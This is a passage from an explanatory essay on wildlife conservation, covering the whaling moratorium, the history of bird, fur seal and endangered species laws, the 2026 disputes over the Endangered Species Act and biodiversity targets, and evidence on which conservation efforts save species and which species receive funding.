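These causes explain why most countries stopped whaling, but not why they voted to stop everyone else. Scientific advice does not fully explain the vote either. When a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium in 1972, the commission's scientists considered a blanket ban unjustified because some stocks could still support hunting, and they preferred a separate limit for each stock. The commission adopted such limits in the mid-1970s, but setting them required estimates of whale numbers and growth that scientists often could not supply. The Dutch had used this uncertainty in the 1950s to argue for continued whaling, but by 1982 opponents of whaling were using it as a reason to stop.

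What people learned about whales as animals probably mattered more. In 1970 the American biologist Roger Payne released an album of humpback songs, many of them recorded by a US Navy engineer off Bermuda. The following year he and Scott McVay reported in *Science* that humpbacks repeat long, structured sequences of sound. The record sold widely, and in 1979 *National Geographic* sent an excerpt to more than 10 million subscribers. The commission had protected humpbacks across most of their range by 1966, so the songs cannot explain that decision. But they helped a popular movement against whaling by letting people imagine humpbacks as musicians. In 1975 Greenpeace activists steered inflatable boats between Soviet harpoon guns and sperm whales off California, and television stations broadcast the film.

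Nobody can separate the effect of the songs from that of the campaigns. Australia is the clearest example of how they might have worked. In 1978 its government asked a retired judge, Sydney Frost, to hold an inquiry into whaling. He considered evidence on whales' brains and the pain that harpoons cause, and recommended a ban, largely on moral grounds. Australia accepted his advice and became a leading opponent of whaling. But the country's last whaling company had decided to close for financial reasons before he reported, so the ban cost Australians very little.

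Many of the votes for the moratorium came from countries with no whaling industry. It needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, and for decades whaling countries could easily block one. Membership of the International Whaling Commission then more than doubled between 1978 and 1982, partly because campaigners encouraged small states to join. Countries without a whaling industry gave up nothing by voting for a ban, so their votes show concern for whales, or a wish to please the campaigners, more than restraint.

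The vote did not bind Japan, Norway, Peru or the Soviet Union, which all objected. The United States threatened to reduce Japan's fishing rights in American waters, and Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988, though it continued killing whales under the convention's exemption for research.

A dispute in the 1990s gives better evidence that attitudes had changed. Scientists estimated that there were about 760,000 minke whales in the Antarctic, a figure they later lowered to about 515,000. They also unanimously recommended a cautious formula they had devised for setting catches. The commission declined to adopt it in 1993, and the chairman of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. When members had ignored their scientists in earlier decades, it was to kill more whales, not fewer. A small minke hunt would not have endangered any species, so many members must have objected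 to whaling for other reasons. The FAO study mentions concern about cruelty and the growth of whale-watching, which gives people a financial reason to keep whales alive.

Industrial whaling ended mainly because whalers had depleted whale populations and vegetable oil had replaced whale oil. Affection for whales, backed by votes and American pressure, helped stop much of the remaining whaling and prevent a large revival as the populations recovered.

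### Who still hunts whales

The moratorium survived another challenge in Hobart, Australia, in October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led to renewed commercial hunting, with support from Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, according to Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. Antigua and Barbuda and St Lucia had both voted for the moratorium in 1982, soon after joining the commission, and their reversal shows how easily countries can change sides when they have little at stake.

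Three countries still hunt whales commercially. Norway resumed in 1993 under its original objection to the whaling moratorium. Its whalers caught 418 minkes in 2026 out of a quota of 1,641, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). Since they used only about a quarter of the quota, something other than the legal limit evidently keeps the catch small.

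Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Its one remaining whaling company had killed 80 fin whales by 9 September 2026, out of a quota of 150. The government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters. Its new factory ship, the only one in the world, caught 70 whales on the voyage before its August 2026 visit to the port of Hakata, according to the Japanese broadcaster KBC. Some Indigenous communities, including in Greenland and Alaska, also hunt whales for food under a separate exemption.

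### Which whales came back

Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have made one of the best recoveries of any large animal. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues (2019) used a population model based on catch records, surveys and genetic data to estimate that their numbers fell from about 27,000 before whaling to only about 450 in the 1950s, then returned to about 25,000. Humpbacks that pass Australia have also recovered strongly. Some 50,000 were travelling to Antarctic feeding grounds in September 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026).

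Antarctic blue whales are still far below their old numbers. Trevor Branch and colleagues (2004) estimated that whalers had reduced them from about 239,000 to 360 by the early 1970s, and that there were about 1,700 in 1996. The population was growing by about 7% a year, which is fast for such a large animal. But whalers had left only 0.15% of the original population, compared with nearly 2% of the South Atlantic humpbacks. Even if the blue whale population kept growing at that rate, it would not return to its original size until the 2060s.

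Some populations may be too small to recover. Soviet whalers killed 681 North Pacific right whales after the convention had protected them, but reported 11. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite an estimate that about 30 remain in the eastern North Pacific.

The North Atlantic right whale has had international protection from commercial whaling since the 1930s, yet fewer than 400 are alive. Ships strike them, and ropes from lobster and crab traps entangle them. Biologists know that slower ships and traps without a permanent rope to the surface would help. Unlike a ban on whaling, both measures impose costs on large industries that are still profitable, and American and Canadian regulators have only partly introduced them.

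## What produced conservation laws, and are they kept?

American rules that protect right whales from ships and fishing ropes rest largely on the Endangered Species Act of 1973. It is the strictest in a series of conservation laws that began in 1869 with a British act to protect seabirds. Such laws are a good place to look for restraint because legislators have to decide in public what people may no longer do for profit, though they may not keep to that decision once it becomes expensive.

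| Law or treaty | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Sea Birds Preservation Act, Britain, 1869 | Nobody may kill or capture listed seabirds between 1 April and 1 August |
| Lacey Act, United States, 1900 | Nobody may carry birds or game across state lines if hunters killed them illegally |
| North Pacific Fur Seal Convention, 1911 | Nobody may hunt fur seals in the open sea |
| Migratory Bird Treaty Act, United States, 1918 | Nobody may kill, capture or sell listed birds, or sell their feathers or eggs, without permission |
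| CITES, 1973 | Countries must ban commercial trade in the most endangered species and require permits for many others |
| Endangered Species Act, United States, 1973 | Nobody may kill or capture endangered animals, and federal agencies may not endanger a listed species |
| Convention on Biological Diversity, 1992 | Members must plan for conservation and report on it |
| High seas treaty, 2023 | Members must assess harmful activities outside national waters and can create protected areas there |

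The laws grew broader over time but not steadily stricter. CITES covers about 40,000 species but applies only when an animal or plant crosses a border. The Convention on Biological Diversity covers all wildlife but qualifies most of its duties with the words "as far as possible and as appropriate". The high seas treaty, in force since January 2026, applies to nearly two-thirds of the ocean but leaves fishing quotas and seabed mining to existing organisations.

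### Seabirds and fur seals

By the 1860s, cheap rail excursions were bringing shooting parties to the cliffs around Flamborough Head in Yorkshire. The parties shot kittiwakes and guillemots from boats in the nesting season, partly for sport and partly for the hat trade, and left the chicks to starve on the ledges. Local clergymen and landowners formed an association to stop the shooting, and Christopher Sykes, a Yorkshire member of Parliament, introduced a bill. Its supporters appealed to mercy and cited Alfred Newton's warnings about extinction. They also argued that the birds' cries warned sailors off the rocks in fog and that flocks of gulls led fishermen to herring.

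Local people lost little under the 1869 act. It did not protect eggs, so men at nearby Bempton kept climbing down the cliffs to collect them for sale until 1954. The act also exempted the islanders of St Kilda, who lived largely on seabirds.

Lost income produced the fur seal treaty. Most northern fur seals bred on a few islands belonging to the United States and Russia, especially the Pribilofs off Alaska. On land, hunters could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with many females. Canadian and Japanese crews shot seals at sea, where they could not easily tell the sexes apart, and killed many nursing mothers, whose pups then died on the beaches. American and British scientists agreed in 1897 that hunting at sea was harming the herd, but governments took another 14 years to ban it. By then the Pribilof herd had fallen from perhaps two million animals to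 a few hundred thousand at most.

The deadlock ended when the United States and Russia each promised Canada and Japan 15% of the skins from their islands, which was worth more to them than a dwindling hunt at sea. By about 1940 the seal herd was well above a million again. The treaty was motivated by prudence rather than benevolence, since the four governments wanted a lasting supply of skins and hunters went on killing seals on land for decades. It may still be the best designed of the early agreements, because it gave every government a reason to keep it.

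### The campaign against feathers

Legislators banned the trade in wild feathers while it was still profitable, so the ban is better evidence of restraint. Egrets grow their finest plumes for the breeding season, so hunters shot the adults at their nests. Around 1903 the plumes sold for about $32 an ounce, more than gold. In 1886 the ornithologist Frank Chapman counted 700 women's hats on two walks through Manhattan, and about three-quarters had feathers or whole birds on them.

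In 1896 two Boston cousins, Harriet Hemenway and Minna Hall, began inviting wealthy friends to tea and asking them to stop wearing feathers. Their group became the Massachusetts Audubon Society, and people in other states soon formed their own. In 1900 Congress passed the Lacey Act, which put federal power behind state game laws. Its sponsor, John Lacey, pointed to the passenger pigeon, which had once flown in flocks of millions but had nearly vanished. The act came too late to save the pigeon, and states could barely police their marshes. In 1905 a man shot and killed Guy Bradley, a warden who guarded Florida's egrets, and a grand jury declined to charge the killer.

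Feather merchants told customers that the plumes were artificial or that birds had shed them. Campaigners used pictures to show otherwise. The Australian ornithologist Arthur Mattingley had photographed egret chicks starving beside their dead parents, and in 1911 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds hired men to carry pictures of the slaughter through London's shopping streets. Many buyers had never intended to starve chicks and, as with DDT, learning of the harm gave them a reason to stop.

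Supporters of protection also told legislators that losing the birds would ruin farmers' crops. Biologists at the US Department of Agriculture had opened thousands of birds' stomachs to find out which insects they ate. In 1913 Congress protected migratory birds and banned imports of wild feathers for hats. Two federal courts then ruled that authority over birds belonged to the states. The government got around this by signing a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed the 1918 act to carry it out. British campaigners introduced their first bill against feather imports in 1908, but merchants and their allies blocked a ban until 1921.

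The American bans came before short hair and small hats helped to reduce demand for feathers, so changing fashion cannot explain them. Moral feeling probably did more to bring them about than ecology or economics. Still, giving up wild birds' feathers was fairly easy for everybody except the merchants and hunters, since milliners could use ribbon or the feathers of farmed ostriches.

### How the Endangered Species Act works

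The Senate passed the Endangered Species Act by 92 to 0, and only four members of the House voted against the final text. Many legislators probably had bald eagles and whooping cranes in mind, and few foresaw what the act might cost.

In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that the Endangered Species Act barred the completion of a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it would destroy the only known home of the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. Congress then created a committee that could grant exemptions from the act. The committee refused to exempt the dam, which its members thought was a poor investment even without the fish, so Congress passed a separate law exempting it. The darter survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers, and they later found more living elsewhere.

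Anyone can petition the government to list a species. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service handles most marine ones. The agency should decide within 90 days whether a petition deserves a full review and within a year whether the species qualifies. If it proposes a listing, it normally has another year to make a final decision. A species is endangered if it is in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, and threatened if it is likely to reach that point. Insect pests cannot qualify. Officials must decide from the scientific evidence alone, and in 1982 Congress made clear that they may not weigh the cost.

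Once a species is on the list, federal agencies must make sure that nothing they do, fund or authorise is likely to jeopardise its survival or ruin habitat that the government has designated as critical. Private citizens must not "take" an endangered animal. The act defines taking with ten verbs, including "hunt", "kill", "trap" and "harm". The government can issue permits for taking animals incidentally during another lawful activity.

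### Has the act prevented extinctions?

In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019), Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues examined 1,747 species, subspecies and populations the government had listed. They found 97 that were extinct or possibly extinct. Of these, 71 were last seen before they were listed. The other 26 disappeared under protection, though biologists have confirmed only four of those extinctions.

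To work out how many would have died out without the act, the team used a simple counterfactual:

**expected extinctions = number of species × risk of extinction over 100 years × share of a century under protection**

The team assumed that listed species face the same extinction risk as species in the Red List's "endangered" category, which earlier researchers had put at 67% over a century. Species had spent an average of 25 years on the list, or a quarter of a century. For all 1,747 species, this gives 1,747 × 0.67 × 0.25 ≈ 293, close to the team's published estimate of 291 extinctions prevented.

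If the true risk was half of the assumed 67%, the estimate would also be halved. The formula also spreads the risk evenly over the century. If a species faced a constant risk each year that came to 67% over a century, its chance of dying out in the first 25 years would be 24%, not 17%, and the estimate would rise to about 420. A more serious weakness is that the formula counts every survival as the act's doing, even where a state government, a zoo or a private group would have saved the species without it. All four researchers worked for the Center for Biological Diversity, an advocacy group that often sues to get species listed.

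The act has made less difference than their claim that it saved more than 99% of listed species suggests. On their own assumptions, about 83% would have survived those 25 years without protection.

The histories of individual species are more convincing than the total. Biologists first described the yellowfin madtom, a small catfish, in 1969 and wrongly presumed it extinct. After others found survivors in Tennessee and Virginia, the government listed the fish in 1977. State and federal officials then worked with a private conservation group to return it to rivers where it used to live, and it now lives in three river systems. Few Americans have heard of this fish, and hardly any profit from it.

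### Why so few species recover

Opponents of the act often point out that only about 2% of listed species have recovered enough to leave the list. Greenwald and colleagues reply that most have not had enough time to recover. Listed birds had been protected for 36 years on average, while the government expected in its plans that recovery would take 63 years.

A 1993 paper warned that the government was listing species only when very few individuals were left. The median population at listing was about 1,000 for animals and fewer than 120 for plants. In *Too few, too late* (2022), Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson repeated the analysis for 1992–2020 and found no significant improvement in population sizes. They suspect that most of these species became rare long ago and that officials are slowly working through a backlog.

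Greenwald and colleagues count 47 species that died out while the government was considering whether to protect them. Species petitioned for in 2000–2009 waited a median of 9.1 years, though the wait fell to 3.0 years for later petitions. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* identifies another 2,204 species that deserve a review. The government's own list of species that warrant protection but have not received it contains 16, none of them in the United States.

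Money is also short. The number of listed species more than quadrupled between 1985 and 2020, while funding per species fell by nearly half. Greenwald and colleagues cite an estimate that the government spends about 3% of what its recovery plans would cost. Paul Ferraro and colleagues (2007) compared listed species with similar unlisted ones and found that listing helped when it came with substantial funding. Without that funding, listed species seemed to do worse than unlisted ones.

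One reason may be that landowners try to avoid the restrictions. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) studied forest plots in North Carolina and found that owners near known woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and to cut them younger. They apparently wanted to sell the timber before the trees grew old enough to attract the birds. These owners knew what woodpeckers needed and used that knowledge to keep them away. In 1995 the government began offering agreements that protected owners from further restrictions if more woodpeckers moved in, which removed much of the reason to cut early.

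### What counts as harm?

Owners of woodpecker habitat had reason to worry because the Fish and Wildlife Service interpreted "harm" broadly. Its definition, first issued in 1975 and narrowed in 1981, included serious habitat damage that actually killed or injured wildlife, for example by preventing animals from breeding or feeding. Landowners and logging interests challenged the definition in a case about the woodpecker and the northern spotted owl, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1995 by six votes to three.

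In July 2026 the Trump administration abolished this definition of "harm", with effect from 14 September. The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) explains the decision by the wording of the statute. The agencies read "harm" as an act aimed at an animal because the other nine verbs describe such acts. They add that Congress dealt with habitat elsewhere in the statute, by restricting federal projects and letting the government buy land. The 1995 ruling held only that the old definition was a reasonable reading, and the judges reached it under a doctrine of deferring to agencies' interpretations, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

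Opponents also argue from the act's text. Congress added permits for incidental taking in 1982, and the majority in 1995 thought this strongly suggested that the act covered more than deliberate attacks. The agencies answer that such permits still have a use, because a crew fishing for a common species may unavoidably catch an endangered one.

The change could matter a great deal on private land. *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition* (Fortozo, 2026) reports that Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, told staff in September that injuring an animal, however seriously, is not a "take" unless the person directly intended to harm it. On that reading, a company that clears a wood to build houses has not taken the birds nesting there, even if they die, because it did not intend to harm them. Federal projects must still avoid critical habitat, and permits issued under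 the old definition remain valid.

Conservation groups sued within days. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America's Wildlife From Trump Administration* (2026) lists manatees, grizzly bears and spotted owls among the animals at risk. Price (2026) reports in *Pushback Mounts Against Trump's Attacks on the Endangered Species Act* that attorneys general from 21 jurisdictions also sued, and that former agency directors from both parties condemned the weakening of habitat protection. On 7 October the Justice Department asked judges in four of the cases to rule in its favour without a trial.

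Other parts of the act are also in dispute, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program keeps a timeline of the cases. On 30 March 2026 a federal judge struck down four regulations from the first Trump administration that had narrowed the act, and the government appealed in May. On 31 March the exemptions committee voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from the act's restrictions, using a national security provision that nobody had invoked before. Rice's whale, of which perhaps 50 remain, lives only in the Gulf.

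The government has publicly defended these changes by citing the limits of federal power and the cost to landowners, ranchers and energy companies. It has not claimed that animals need less habitat than biologists thought. Scientific knowledge supports the act, but the act lost its near-unanimous support in Congress once it began to stop profitable projects. Since then, protection has depended heavily on citizens' right to sue and on judges who hold officials to what Congress promised in 1973.

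### Targets for the whole world

No court can enforce the targets of the Convention on Biological Diversity. In 2010 its member governments set 20 targets for the following decade, including an end to harmful subsidies and protection for at least 17% of land. The convention's final assessment in 2020 found that they had fully met none and partly met six. They came closest on targets they could meet by designating protected areas, and they did badly on subsidies.

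In December 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted 23 new targets for 2030. These include protecting 30% of land and sea, raising $200 billion a year for nature and cutting harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year. The United States is not bound by the targets because it never ratified the convention.

Members have been better at planning than at carrying out the plans. By August 2026, 172 of them had set national targets and 130 had sent in progress reports, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026). But Varshney (2026), in *CBD COP17*, reports that fewer than half of the national targets that governments assessed were on track. The world was on course to meet only one of the 23 global targets, the one on the effects of climate change on wildlife. Even if countries keep all their promises on protected areas, these areas will cover about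 23% of land and water by 2030, short of the 30% target, according to Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature*.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Global review of collective progress* explains that these findings rest mainly on governments' own reports. Governments seldom have a reason to understate their progress, so actual progress may be worse.

Members discussed the results in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. They agreed a text that "notes with deep concern" that they will miss the 2030 goals unless they act much faster, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Much of the argument was about money. Rich countries had not delivered the $20 billion or more a year that they had promised poorer ones by 2025. Members had also launched a fund two years earlier to reward communities for genetic resources from nature, but it was still nearly empty.

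The conference did produce nearly $2 billion in new funding and a list of priorities called the Yerevan Pathway. Both are useful, but $2 billion is a tenth of what rich countries had promised to provide every year. Members will next meet in Ecuador in 2028, two years before the deadline.

### Paying to protect nature and paying to damage it

Governments spend far more on activities that damage nature than on protecting it. Andrew Deutz and colleagues (2020), in *Financing Nature*, estimated both amounts for the same year. Doug Koplow and Ronald Steenblik (2022) used a wider definition of harmful subsidies, which includes support for fossil fuels.

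| Money per year | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Public and private spending on biodiversity, 2019 | $124–143 billion |
| The most harmful subsidies to farming, forestry and fishing, 2019 | $274–542 billion |
| All environmentally harmful subsidies, 2022 study | At least $1.8 trillion |

Harmful subsidies are roughly two to four times as large as all spending on biodiversity by the narrower measure, and about 13 times as large by the wider one. These ratios show what governments are willing to pay for, but they don't measure damage. A dollar of subsidized diesel for a trawler may do far more harm than a dollar of support for a grain farmer, and some subsidies keep poor people fed.

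Subsidies are a revealing test because ending one saves the government money. The farmers, fishing companies or fuel users who receive it know exactly what they would lose, so they organise to keep it. The benefits of ending it are spread thinly over everyone else, and wild animals cannot lobby.

Pressures unrelated to conservation can force reforms that benefit nature. In 1984 New Zealand's government was in financial trouble and, to save money, began to abolish nearly all its farm subsidies, some of which had encouraged farmers to clear and fertilise steep hillsides. Partly as a result, the number of sheep fell from 70 million in 1982 to fewer than 25 million today, and scrub and forest returned to some of the hills. But when dairy farming became more profitable, farmers expanded their herds on the plains and polluted many of the rivers there.

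Governments have also begun to limit fishing subsidies. Since September 2025, a World Trade Organization agreement has banned subsidies for illegal fishing and restricted those for catching overfished stocks. Negotiators worked on it for more than 20 years and still have not agreed on broader limits to subsidies that help fleets grow too large.

### Do governments lack knowledge?

Astrid Schomaker, executive secretary of the Convention on Biological Diversity, said in Yerevan, "We know what needs to change." She added that countries could not protect nature while they kept paying for its destruction (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026). In the published text of her closing speech, she complained of the "persistent scourge of subsidies harming biodiversity" (Convention on Biological Diversity,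 2026).

Schomaker's job is to press governments to act, so she has a reason to play down what they do not know. The same press release lists limited access to data and knowledge among the obstacles, alongside money and technology. IDDRI, a French policy institute, notes that the global report had little information on whether governments' policies work. An official may know that a wetland is losing its birds but not whether a new reserve, cleaner water or fewer foxes would save them. Poorer countries may also have too few biologists to find out, and the money that rich countries did not provide would have helped to pay for some.

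But ignorance explains little of what has gone wrong with the main laws and targets. The American government knew by 1993 that it was listing species too late, and it kept doing so. In 2010, members of the convention promised to end or reform harmful subsidies by 2020. They missed that deadline and in 2022 moved it to 2030.

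## Does protection save species, and which species receive it?

A government can miss every conservation target it sets and still save species from extinction. Researchers estimate how often this happens by assessing whether those species would have survived without help. Their results are the strongest evidence in the human record that people who learn why a species is dying out will sometimes work hard to save it.

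### Extinctions that did not happen

Researchers cannot withdraw protection from half the world's rhinos as an experiment, so they estimate what would have happened without it from population counts, trends, computer models and expert judgement, as *Evaluating past and future contributions of conservation programs to species recovery* explains. For a rare parrot, they would establish how many birds there were at the start, what was killing them and what conservationists did about it, then judge how the parrots would have fared if that work had stopped. This is more careful than assuming that every species faces the same risk of extinction, as Greenwald and colleagues did for the Endangered Species Act.

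Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, used this method for the years since 1993. They began with 368 birds and 263 mammals that had fallen below 250 mature individuals, and kept the species that still faced a threat and had received help. After specialists checked the list, 39 birds and 21 mammals remained. Panels of 28 and 26 evaluators then anonymously estimated the chance that each species would have died out in the wild by 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. The evaluators discussed their answers in conference calls and could then revise them.

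In the ranges below, the lower figures cover species with a median estimate of at least 90%, and the higher figures cover those with a median estimate above 50%. Both include a few species that survived only in captivity.

| | Birds | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Extinctions prevented, 1993–2020 | 21–32 | 7–16 |
| Known or strongly suspected extinctions, 1993–2020 | 10 | 5 |
| Extinctions prevented, 2010–2020 | 9–18 | 2–7 |
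| Known or strongly suspected extinctions, 2010–2020 | 1 | 0 |

Without conservation, 43 to 63 bird and mammal species would probably have gone extinct since 1993, instead of 15.

All the evaluators also co-wrote the paper, and people who work in conservation may overrate what it achieves. But the method doesn't count any species that failed the first filters, and it leaves out reptiles, fish and plants. Some of the rescues may also be temporary, as one of the mammals is the vaquita, a Mexican porpoise of which about ten remain.

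The newest evaluation, *Inevitable fates* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026), identified 147 bird and mammal species that have had fewer than 50 individuals in the wild at some point since 1950. Six had become that rare too recently to judge. Among the other 141, it compared species that received direct help, such as predator control, nest boxes or captive breeding, with species that received none. Laws and park boundaries did not count as direct help. This method doesn't require experts to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

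| Latest status | Direct help (51 species) | No direct help (90 species) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 animals | 61% | 2% |
| Fewer than 100 | 27% | 61% |
| Extinct | 12% | 37% |

The Lord Howe woodhen, an Australian island bird, was down to about 23 in the late 1970s. Conservationists removed the island's pigs and cats, bred the birds in captivity and later eradicated the rats. By 2024 there were 1,638 woodhens.

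Conservationists did not choose these species at random. They may have favoured problems they knew how to solve, such as rats on an island, over those with no good remedy yet, such as the malaria killing Hawaii's forest birds. Assessors may also list poorly known species as rarer than they are, which would inflate the group that received no help. But the link between help and recovery remained when the researchers randomly removed half of the doubtful cases. Help also tended to begin while numbers were still falling, so the link probably doesn't just reflect recoveries that were already under way.

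In these rescues, people did more than stop doing harm, and they had little to gain from most of the animals. But nearly two-thirds of the species that fell to their last 50 individuals received no direct help.

Conservation has been much more successful at preventing extinction than at preventing decline. Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, found that 1,220 amphibians, birds and mammals had moved into a worse Red List category since 1980 and only 201 into a better one. Twenty-five species went from the safest category to critically endangered, and none did the reverse. *A global indicator of species recovery* scores how close a sample of species is to full recovery. The average score fell from 64% in 1950 to 45% in 2020, but the researchers estimate that it would have fallen to 30% without conservation.

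### How often ordinary projects work

Last-minute rescues may not be typical of conservation. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) pooled 186 studies of all kinds of projects, some with data going back to 1890. Each study compared how wildlife changed with a project and without it. Many tracked several species or measures, which gave 665 trials.

| Result of the project | Share of trials |
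|---|---|
| Wildlife increased, and did better than without the project | 45.4% |
| Wildlife declined, but more slowly than without it | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |
| Wildlife increased, but less than without it | 11.6% |
| Wildlife declined, and did worse than without it | 20.6% |

About two-thirds of the trials showed a benefit, and almost a third did worse than doing nothing. In India, for example, people who pulled up an invasive seaweed helped it spread. In the United States, herbicide meant for invasive plants also harmed native wildflowers. Controlling invasive species still had the largest average benefit of the four well-studied methods, and protected areas had the smallest.

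Journals may be more likely to publish successes. The team tested for this and concluded that any bias was minimal, since it would take 1,280 unpublished studies that found no effect to overturn the overall result. But such a test can't account for projects that nobody evaluated, and groups that measure their results against a counterfactual are probably better run than most. Half the studies also came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, although the tropics have far more threatened species. The true success rate worldwide is probably below two-thirds.

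### Protected areas in remote places

Governments tend to put parks and reserves on mountains or far from roads, where few people want to farm. People would clear less of this land even without protection, so comparing a park with all the land outside it overstates the park's effect. Researchers instead match each protected plot with an unprotected one that has a similar slope, soil and distance from a road. Suppose people clear 2% of the forest in a park, 20% of all the forest outside it and 5% of the forest on the matched plots. The park has saved 3% of its forest, whereas a comparison with all the forest outside would give 18%.

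Kwaw Andam and colleagues (2008) used matching to compare protected forest in Costa Rica with similar unprotected forest. They estimated that without protection, people would have cleared about a tenth of the protected forest, and that older methods overstated the benefit by more than 65%. Mongabay's *Conservation programs must embrace causal evidence when evaluating impact* (2026) calls the study a classic, but when Caruana, Bull and colleagues reviewed 614 evaluations of protected areas from the past two decades, they found that half still relied on simple comparisons.

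Better studies usually find a modest benefit. Papunen, Maeda and Eklund (2026), in *Earth observation and causal inference in assessing protected area effectiveness*, cite a global estimate that about 71% of protected areas prevent some forest loss, but together they prevent only 30% of the loss that would otherwise occur. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed effectiveness of global protected areas in resisting habitat loss*, studied more than 160,000 areas and found a similar figure, 33%, for habitat in general. In Ethiopia, strictly protected areas reduced forest loss by 25%, according to *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas*.

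These percentages measure restraint almost directly. People clear roughly a third less protected land than they would have without the protection. The effect varies widely because some parks have guards and others have no enforcement. In Europe, protected land fared no differently from matched unprotected land for up to 30 years, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Why Europe's forests aren't as green as they look*. Officials had either protected land that nobody was about to develop or allowed farming and other business to continue.

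Forest cover is also an imperfect measure of how animals are faring, since hunters can wipe out a forest's animals and leave the trees standing. The evidence on mammals is somewhat more encouraging. Places protected since the 1970s lost 10.3% of their mammal species, while places never protected lost 20.7%, according to *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions*. The researchers adjusted for differences in location, but unmeasured differences could still have affected the result.

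### Which species get the money

Benoit Guénard of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues totaled the funding for 14,566 conservation projects between 1992 and 2016. Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species* gives the breakdown. Most of the remaining money went to projects covering several groups at once.

| Group | Share of funding |
|---|---|
| Vertebrates | 82.9% |
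| Plants | 6.6% |
| Invertebrates | 6.6% |
| Fungi and algae | Less than 0.2% |

Birds and mammals received 85% of the conservation money for vertebrates, and most mammal projects were for large species such as elephants and rhinos. Amphibians received less than 3%, although they are the most endangered class of vertebrates, according to Inside Climate News' *'Beauty Bias' for Wildlife Among the Public and Researchers Could Jeopardize Conservation*. About 41% of amphibian species are threatened, compared with about 12% of bird species. The total was also small, at $1.93 billion over 25 years, or about $77 million a year, according to University of Hong Kong's *Who gets the lion's share* (2025).

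Size and popularity influence official spending too. Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman (1996) found that American agencies spent more on large animals and on what people regard as higher forms of life than the danger to each species justified. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* describes a later study that found a species' popularity on the internet affected its funding more than its official priority did. Martino Adamo and colleagues (2021) found a similar bias in research on plants. Botanists working in the south-western Alps had paid more attention to tall plants and blue flowers, but no extra attention to rare species.

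Likeness to humans has a similar effect. Aurélien Miralles and colleagues (2019) showed several thousand people pairs of photographs of living things. Some participants chose the one whose feelings they could understand better, and others chose the one they would save from death. The longer ago a species' ancestors had separated from ours, the less empathy and compassion it received. Choosing between photographs costs nothing, but the funding figures suggest that people spend money in much the same way.

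Fundraisers defend the bias by arguing that money raised for a popular animal protects a habitat that many other species share. This is partly true. China's panda reserves also contain many birds, mammals and amphibians that live nowhere else. But Sheng Li and colleagues (2020) found that leopards had disappeared from 81% of the protected areas set up in the panda's range, and dholes, a kind of wild dog, from 95%. Protecting bamboo forest for pandas did not preserve enough prey or safe space for large predators.

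Some unglamorous species do get devoted care. After a predatory snail from Florida wiped out most of French Polynesia's tree snails, zoos kept several *Partula* species alive in plastic tanks for decades. They have released thousands of snails since 2015, and in 2024 biologists confirmed that one species was breeding in the wild again. But *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* found that conservation work was clearly insufficient or absent for 58% of threatened land species, though some of this work may be missing from the databases.

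People favour birds over frogs, even though frogs are in more danger on average and biologists have good evidence that they can feel pain. Moral insight would give people no reason for this preference. It looks more like affection, which does motivate people to protect animals but is unreliable for any species they find small, ugly or strange.

### How the great apes are doing

Great apes should benefit from such a bias more than any other wild animals. They are our closest relatives, they are famous, and every country where they live protects them by law. The estimates below come mostly from surveys in the 2010s, because counting apes in dense forest is slow. Researchers usually count their sleeping nests.

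| Ape | Estimated number in the wild | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Under 200,000 to over 400,000 | Falling |
| Bornean orangutan | About 100,000 | Falling |
| Sumatran orangutan | About 14,000 | Falling |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Fewer than 800 | Falling |
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 | Rising |

Hunters kill chimpanzees for meat, farmers and loggers clear their forests, and diseases such as Ebola kill many more. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues (2017) estimated that the western subspecies declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014. Mining is a growing danger. Jessica Junker and colleagues (2024) calculated that existing and planned mines could affect up to 180,000 of Africa's great apes, more than a third of the total. Some of those mines supply metals for electric cars and wind turbines.

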